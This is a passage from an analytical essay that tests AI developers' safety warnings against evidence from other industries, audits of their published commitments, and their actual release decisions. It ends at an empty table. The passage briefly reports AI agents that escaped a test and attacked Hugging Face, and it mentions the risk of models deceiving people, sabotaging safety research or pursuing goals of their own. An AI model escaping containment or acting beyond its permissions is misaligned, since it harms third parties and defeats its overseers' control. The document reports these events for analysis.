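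The trend doesn't prove that INPO caused the improvement. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with them. Any of several other changes could have reduced shutdowns without INPO. After Three Mile Island the NRC also stationed inspectors at the plants and required better training. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s the owners of many reactors sold their power in competitive markets, and lost money every day a reactor was out of service.

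INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argues that such cases show INPO failing to enforce its standards, because those standards are higher than the NRC's and a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's.

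INPO probably did more than Responsible Care, and the differences between them suggest why. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later summarised the research as showing that effective programmes have impartial compliance checks and somebody outside the industry who can punish members. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005 without much punishment, and its members' conduct did not measurably change. INPO's inspectors looked at the work itself, its members' insurance premiums depended on their grades, and a regulator could close their plants. It also had few members, who hardly competed with each other when it began. One successful programme can't show which of these features mattered most. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no American agency can shut them down as the NRC can shut down a reactor.

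### Good conduct followed by bad

A company's good conduct may make later bad conduct more likely. Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) studied 49 of the largest American companies and found that those that had behaved more responsibly towards employees, customers and others later behaved more irresponsibly. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a public show of being moral.

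Forty-nine companies is a small sample, and the pattern has other possible explanations. Journalists and campaigners watch some companies more closely than others, and may record more of their good and bad deeds. A company that expects a scandal may also do good works in advance. The study therefore gives only weak support for the idea that safety efforts make a company careless, but it is a reason not to assume that a careful company will stay careful.

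### What large companies disclose about AI

The survey by Saeri and colleagues comes closer to studying warnings, because it records what companies say about AI rather than which programmes they join. Of the world's 100 largest listed companies, 32 publicly acknowledged no AI risk, and 71 reported doing something to reduce AI risks.

These two figures don't show whether the companies that acknowledged a risk did more to address it. Only 68 companies acknowledged one, so at least three reported a safety measure without acknowledging any risk. The number that did both could be from 39 to 68. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure with the risk it addressed, but the companies rarely gave enough detail.

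Saeri and colleagues compared statements by 100 companies with the judgments of 272 experts and found no correlation between how severe a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. The experts put AI developers' race to build systems at the expense of safety among the most severe risks, but none of the companies mentioned it. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their sector was vulnerable to it, but no more likely to do so if the experts thought they were responsible for dealing with it. This suggests that companies mainly disclose what could hurt them and say less about the harm they could do to others.

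The survey probably understates how much AI developers disclose, because it left out the documents that accompany individual models, where developers often discuss dangerous abilities. It also covers only early 2026, so it can't show what any company did after acknowledging a risk. Researchers who score AI developers on their written promises can test that more directly.

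## Experiments and audience studies: how people respond when a seller warns

A company has more reason to warn about its product if warnings win it trust or customers. Researchers can test whether they do by showing a warning to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Random choice avoids the selection effect that made Responsible Care hard to judge, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But most participants are students or paid volunteers reading a short text about a company they will never deal with.

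### Confessing before somebody else tells

Trial lawyers say a witness or defendant is "stealing thunder" when they admit a damaging fact before the other side can reveal it. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic on mock jurors. In an assault trial with 257 students, some never learned the damaging fact, some heard it from the prosecutor, and some heard it first from the defence lawyer. A second experiment used a civil trial with 148 students. In both experiments, the fact hurt a side less when that side revealed it first, apparently because jurors then found that side more credible.

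The gain in trust is usually small. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues pooled six of their own experiments, including unpublished results, in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (2024). The 1,573 participants, students in Canada and Spain, read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. In the main experiment, students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 4.75 out of 9 when he confessed and 3.76 when a committee exposed him. Across all six experiments, the correlation between confessing and trust was 0.13, so confessing explained less than 2% of the variation in trust ratings.

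Trust rose further when the wrongdoer explained why he had come forward. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found no sign that these benefits depended on his making amends, which suggests that a confession can earn trust without any change in conduct. In an experiment on corporations, however, an admission did more for a company's credibility if the company also acted on it.

A Dutch experiment tested something closer to a company warning about its own product. Sixty-five students read a news story about a cholesterol drug that could cause headaches, and could then order a free health CD-ROM from the drug's maker. Of the 34 students who read that the company had announced the problem itself, 20 ordered one, compared with 4 of the 31 who read that an outside agency had announced it. That is a huge difference for such a small change to the story, and 65 people are too few to rely on. In two follow-ups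 with 71 and 74 students, on a chemical spill and an insurer's rejected claims, self-disclosure raised trust only for companies with a bad reputation.

Later experiments had conflicting results on whether speaking first helps a company whose product is dangerous, the case most relevant here. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) tested 273 Dutch participants and found that a company did better by speaking first when its product had harmed people. Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, tested 180 Dutch participants and found that speaking first helped only when the company had done something immoral, not when its product had harmed people.

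Suspicion can also remove the benefit. Lee (2016) found in *Weathering the crisis* that stealing thunder worked only while participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Reporters have questioned AI companies' motives so openly that many people who hear the warnings will already have considered that they might be meant to persuade.

These experiments mostly compare confession with exposure, but a company can also stay silent and may never be exposed. Suppose that admitting a hazard would cost it $6 million in lost sales and being exposed would cost $10 million. Confessing is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. Stealing thunder could therefore explain a warning about a hazard that outsiders are about to discover, but it gives a company little reason to reveal one that nobody else suspects. It also concerns faults that a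 company has already committed, whereas the largest dangers in the AI warnings have not happened yet.

### Tobacco companies' advertisements against teenage smoking

In the late 1990s American tobacco companies began paying for television advertisements against teenage smoking. Some were aimed at teenagers, such as Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke", and others urged parents to talk to their children. *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) combined television ratings from 75 media markets with surveys of 103,172 school students between 1999 and 2002.

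The advertisements aimed at young people generally had no beneficial association with students' beliefs, intentions or smoking. But students in grades 10 and 12 (roughly 15 to 18 years old) who had greater exposure to the advertisements aimed at parents tended to see less harm in smoking, approve of it more and intend to smoke. They also had 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. If 25% of a group would otherwise have smoked, 12% higher odds would raise that to about 27%.

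Nobody assigned towns to see the advertisements in this observational study, so the advertisements may not have caused the extra smoking. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, Wakefield and colleagues adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising. Places with heavier exposure could still have differed in ways they did not measure. Television ratings also measure only the average exposure in a market, so they can't identify which students saw an advertisement.

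Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young people over time and asked which campaigns they remembered. Those who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke" became more likely to say they would smoke soon, but were not significantly more likely to start. Those who recalled "truth", a campaign independent of the industry, were less likely to start. These findings partly support the earlier result, though they concern the advertisements for teenagers, not those for parents. Teenagers drawn to smoking may also remember a cigarette company's advertisement better. One of the researchers worked for the foundation that ran "truth".

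The advertising campaign may have improved the companies' reputation more than teenagers' health. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023) describes a study in which young people who had seen the advertisements viewed the tobacco industry more favourably than those who had not. The group, which campaigns against the industry, thinks the advertisements were meant to have this effect.

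### "When the fun stops, stop"

British gambling companies put the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" in betting-shop windows, on their websites and in their advertisements from 2014 to 2021. It is a mild warning, and critics objected that it drew attention to the word "fun". *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised experiments that tested the slogan on people who already gambled. Participants received real money and kept whatever they did not bet.

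In the first experiment, 506 people decided whether to accept a series of football bets. Those who saw the slogan took 41.3% of the bets, compared with 37.8% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, 1,500 people could play online roulette. Those who saw the slogan in its usual yellow bet about 3.6% more of their available money than those who saw no slogan, though the plausible range was zero to 7.3%. A black-and-white version made no detectable difference. In the third, 1,003 people were offered football bets, and the slogan had no reliable effect. The slogan did not reduce gambling in any of the three experiments, and there is only weak evidence that it increased gambling.

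In October 2021 most of the industry switched to the slogan "Take time to think". *Evaluation of the 'take time to think' safer gambling message* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 2,278 British gamblers, who each earned £5 by typing out codes and could then bet the money on roulette. One group saw no slogan, another saw it on the screen throughout, and a third saw it throughout and also had to close a pop-up showing it before they could play. Neither version reliably changed how much people bet, how many times they spun the wheel, how fast they played or whether they clicked for help. The experiment had at least a 79% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in the share of money bet, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

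Both tests covered a few minutes of play, so they might have missed effects that a slogan has over a longer period. Messages that suggest a specific action can change what gamblers do. Newall and colleagues cite field studies in which messages encouraged customers to set deposit limits. The British government has decided to replace the industry's slogans with independently designed messages.

A slogan that doesn't reduce betting costs a company almost no sales, so printing it is a poor sign of restraint.

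### Moral licensing in the laboratory

A warning may also affect the people who give it. Executives who have spoken frankly about a danger could feel freer to take risks with it, an effect called moral licensing. The comparison of 49 American companies suggested a similar effect for good conduct in general. Psychologists have tested moral licensing on individuals, with disappointing results.

In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, 46 students wrote a story about themselves and could then pledge money to charity. Those who used flattering words pledged $1.07 on average, those who used neutral words $2.71, and those who used unflattering words $5.30. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg tried three times to reproduce the 2009 findings on donations and cooperation, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time.

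The same three researchers then averaged 91 moral licensing studies and found an effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. But journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019 and got an effect of 0.18 with one method and slightly below zero with another. Moral licensing may exist, but the evidence is too uncertain to predict how an AI developer will behave after a warning. The experiments also measured what somebody did minutes after a trivial good deed, while a company's decision to release a product involves many people over months.

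### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of future catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, as critics such as Kayser-Bril fear. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

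Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested.

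Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The only evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where participants expected the impact of present harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment, with more participants, did not reproduce it. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

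This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who worry about extinction stop caring about bias. A subtler version could still be true, because asking people about bias in a survey draws their attention to it. Warnings about extinction might also distract legislators with little time or journalists with limited space, whom the experiments did not study. The headlines also did not come from AI companies.

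### Does danger make AI look more valuable?

Nobody seems to have tested the theory that warnings work as advertising for AI. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people can believe that without seeing a reason to pay for AI. Their second experiment also measured how powerful people thought AI was, which is more relevant to the theory. The result isn't in the article's main text, but the data are in a public archive.

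The most relevant experiments were designed to answer other questions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material. Most packets tested the effect of describing AI as if it were human. One, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society, and the researchers included it to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

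*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk. The median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. The respondents had chosen to attend, and they could believe the speaker about the risk without admiring the companies that create it.

Excessive enthusiasm can put buyers off. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports a crowdfunding experiment in which people were less willing to pledge money to a project that described its use of AI in very positive terms (average score 3.2) than to one that used moderate language (4.6). They also thought the creator of the enthusiastic project was less competent, because they suspected exaggeration. A sober warning might avoid that suspicion, but it might also frighten customers who would be liable for an accident.

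Evidence from outside the laboratory is no more conclusive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the growth in AI investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, so he is not neutral, but the explanation is plausible.

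A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask two groups of business customers what they would pay for the same AI model, and show only one group the developer's warning. A third group could read the same warning from an independent scientist, which would show whether it matters that the warning comes from the seller.

### Why an effect does not prove an intention

Even if that test found that warnings raised the price by 10%, it would not show why the companies gave them. An honest mechanic who tells customers about faults in his own work may gain business whether or not he had that in mind. A failed message does not show bad faith either, since some of the people who wrote the gambling slogans may have hoped they would work.

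Evidence of a company's intentions has to come from what it knew and planned. Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth smoking prevention programmes, acknowledged under questioning at a trial that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. Public health campaigns try to persuade people never to start. Her testimony shows that the company's goal was narrower than its critics wanted, but not that the company expected its advertisements for parents to make teenagers smoke more.

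The focus groups that Philip Morris ran before explaining its support for FDA regulation are more revealing. Similar records from an AI developer, such as tests of how a draft warning affected customers' interest in its models, would be much better evidence for the advertising theory than any experiment on the public. If a company learned that a warning was increasing sales of a product it considered too dangerous, and changed neither the warning nor the product, it could no longer call the increase an accident.

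## Audits: whether AI developers kept their written promises

Since 2023 the largest AI developers have made written commitments to governments and published policies on dangerous models. Outsiders can read these promises, although they can rarely see what a developer intends. Some researchers have looked for evidence that the companies kept their promises, and others have asked whether the promises were specific enough to check.

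### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

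In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. That average counts the software company Palantir as zero, but the paper's detailed table gives it full marks. Using the table's score would raise the average to 23%.

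A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Anthropic, for example, scored 67% on the model weights commitment because it got points for two of the three indicators. It got one for describing its security measures and another for having a programme to detect insider threats. It got no point for limiting access to staff who need it, because it mentioned tools for managing access in its policy but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

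Yet according to its policy page, Anthropic had outlined plans in October 2024 to give employees only temporary access to the weights, and only with approval (Anthropic, 2026). It called these plans non-binding, so Wang and colleagues had some reason to withhold the point. But the zero does not mean that any Anthropic employee could copy the weights.

A point can be equally uninformative. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points for marking AI-generated audio and images, which its models did not produce. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

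The scores also don't measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The forum may have helped them, but its members included some of the richest technology companies, which can afford to hire more safety staff and publish more documents.

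### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they would detect and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted six companies that had not done so, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. This is better evidence of broken promises than a zero in the White House study, because these companies had specifically promised to publish.

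Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. They used 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies scored lower for saying they "may consider" a step than for saying they would take it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

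AI developers can fairly object that nuclear power had decades to develop its safety practices, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance measures, such as a risk committee or an independent auditor, which companies could copy from banks and airlines. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while most others scored zero. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

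SaferAI graded the companies' written promises but did not check whether they kept them. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting those results. A company may also take precautions that it never describes in public.

### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both weakened some of their commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Its February draft also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published a month after the model, left out the specific thresholds set in the draft.

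Google DeepMind's third framework was vaguer than its second in several places. For the threshold on AI that speeds up AI research, the second version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the third refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw decisions under the framework. It added a provision that lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risk with that of competitors' models.

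The last change may matter most. If every developer may release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, eight such releases would more than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without any company breaking its own rule. The companies have a reasonable argument for such provisions, because one developer's caution achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere.

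In its first framework, OpenAI promised a team effort to find new kinds of risk and called its existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive". The revised version that SaferAI assessed made no comparable commitment. On paper, OpenAI still had firmer oversight than Google DeepMind, including a board committee with access to management's safety decisions and a board that could reverse them.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. A company might drop a threshold because it learned the threshold measured the wrong thing, or because a new model was about to pass it. Unless the company explains the change, outsiders can't tell which. These comparisons cover only a few companies, so they don't show that frameworks are getting weaker in general. But KQED reported in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk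 and rates nine leading developers, had warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of model ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards required at each level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection.

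Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

That month Anthropic also published a list of its own lapses, which it had found itself. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic said they posed minimal risk. It then relaxed the rule it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

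In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the next level of safeguards for some models, including software that blocks answers useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have built such strong defences without it. He was an employee and can't know what would have happened otherwise, but the policy seems to have influenced the company. In the same month Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protecting models from sophisticated insiders.

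On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to growth and competitiveness.
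- No company could meet the highest security levels alone. A RAND report had called one of them "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add two arguments that Anthropic made elsewhere. The first is that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could force the company to pause.

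The second argument makes the timing of the change look worse. On 10 February Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace a junior researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule out that ability. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks after the statement, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not hiding the problem.

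### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing safeguards, but it moved stronger ones, such as protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments, to its recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

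Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It says it will grade its own progress on the goals, but that they are not "hard commitments." Outside experts must review the risk reports only under certain conditions, and no Anthropic model had met those conditions when the policy came out.

Some people had relied on the promise to pause. Critics said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that a voluntary pause had never been one of the policy's main aims, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

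They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They argue that if no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

Anthropic did not break its promise in the narrow sense, because it withdrew the commitment before declaring that a model had passed a threshold the company was not ready for. But if a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it would hurt its business, the promise does not commit it to any sacrifice. BP's oil production target had the same weakness. Anthropic's reasons fit Schelling's account of a sincere company that can't be careful unless its competitors are too, but a company that only wanted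 to keep selling could have given the same reasons.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause, which any developer can do without having made a promise. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, giving people other than Anthropic's managers some control over who checks its work. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

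### Enforcement in California

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $12 billion takes in $1 million in about 44 minutes, so the publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

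The first public accusation came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

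OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

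The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which lets a company write, interpret and change the rule it must follow. If vague wording turns out to be a good defence, the law will give developers a reason to write vaguely. They can also limit what they put in the document the law covers. Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, and SaferAI judged it less comprehensive than the voluntary policy that Anthropic rewrote two months later.

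By early December 2026 there seems to have been no penalty for breaching a framework, but other lawsuits had begun. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after agents running on the company's experimental models escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint's title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

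Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on unfair competition law, since private groups can't sue for penalties under SB 53. Court-ordered disclosure in either case could eventually provide the internal documents that AI researchers have lacked. From January 2027 California must also publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will reveal less. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the report's information will be anonymised and combined.

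### Whether the companies that warn most score highest

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives gave the most prominent warnings of 2026, took the top two places in both studies. A random ranking of SaferAI's 12 companies would put these two companies in the top two places only 1 time in 66, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but there are several others.

The companies that warn may care more about safety. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, however, so the two companies are not independent examples. Having a very capable model can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also build such models and scored between 16% and 21%. xAI also weakens the pattern because it scored below the median, even though its framework describes loss of control as one of the most prominent AI risks.

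Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured safety. Both studies scored what companies had published, and a company that talks a lot about danger will probably also publish a lot about it. One of SaferAI's criteria rewards leaders for acknowledging risks, and xAI got half marks on it partly for its warnings. Anthropic had another advantage because its policy came first and other companies modelled theirs on it.

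Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause. OpenAI got full marks in the White House study for testing its models for dangerous abilities, based on documents from before 2025. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test in 2026.

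## Observed conduct: what AI developers withheld, paused and released

What companies kept off the market, and for how long, is better evidence of whether they ever turned down business because of a danger than scores for their published promises, which can't show this. The longest such record covering several AI companies is for facial recognition, software that matches a photograph of a face against a database.

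### Facial recognition and the police

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM made two of the products. A later test found similar errors in Amazon's software, Rekognition. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching faces.

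On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against the police spread across the United States. Three companies announced limits within three weeks:

- IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. It also opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.
- Amazon barred the police from using Rekognition's facial recognition for one year from 10 June, and hoped that Congress would pass rules in that time. Groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using it.
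- Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law, grounded in human rights, governed its use.

These limits cost the companies little. Microsoft said it had no police customers at the time, and CNBC reported that IBM's facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue. Amazon had police customers, but the *Washington Post* had reported in 2019 that the best known of them, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month. All three companies acted after outsiders had published evidence of errors, and when selling to the police was unusually unpopular.

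Amazon's later conduct is the best evidence of restraint. By May 2021 the protests had faded and Congress had passed no law, so Amazon could have let its ban lapse, but it extended the ban until further notice. The ban covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and Rekognition's other features remain on sale. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon said this did not break the ban.

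In 2020 IBM told Congress in a letter that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a system that would let police and immigration officers match faces and fingerprints. Relying on the words "general purpose", IBM answered that the system was consistent with its 2020 commitment because it could not process live video and was not for mass surveillance. That may be literally true, but many readers of the letter would have thought that IBM had left this business.

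Microsoft's promise did not mention federal agencies. Within a week the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that the company had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018. Microsoft later tightened its rules, and in 2024 it barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. It had also supported a Washington State bill, whose main sponsor worked at Microsoft, that passed in March 2020 and allows police to use the technology under certain conditions.

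American police still had access to facial recognition. The chief executive of Clearview AI, a smaller company that sells to them, told the BBC in 2023 that police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

### GPT-2

OpenAI withheld a language model before anyone had reported harm from it. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. It said people might use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to write fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

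OpenAI had used the delay to learn more, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the August version's, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72, so holding back the full model would have prevented little misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had also built their own copy of it, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

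Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay cost OpenAI little money, because it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell. It never published the weights of GPT-3, the next model. Instead, it sold access from 2020, which it said would help it stop misuse and pay for research. Keeping a model private had become a way to make money as well as a precaution, so later decisions not to publish one are weak evidence of restraint.

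### Restricted access to Mythos

Customers wanted Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but when the company announced the first version in April 2026, it said it had no plans for a general release. It said the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million of free use.

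This is a stronger case of restraint than GPT-2, because Anthropic gave up sales before anyone was known to have used the model in an attack. But the organisations it chose included some of the customers AI companies most want, and they were to pay for access once their free use ran out. OpenAI, a competitor, argued that month against limiting such abilities to "a small number of selected organizations".

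Anthropic later narrowed the restriction. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described in its announcement as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic now mainly gives up sales for certain uses, which costs it much less than withholding the whole model from the public.

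### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and September 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
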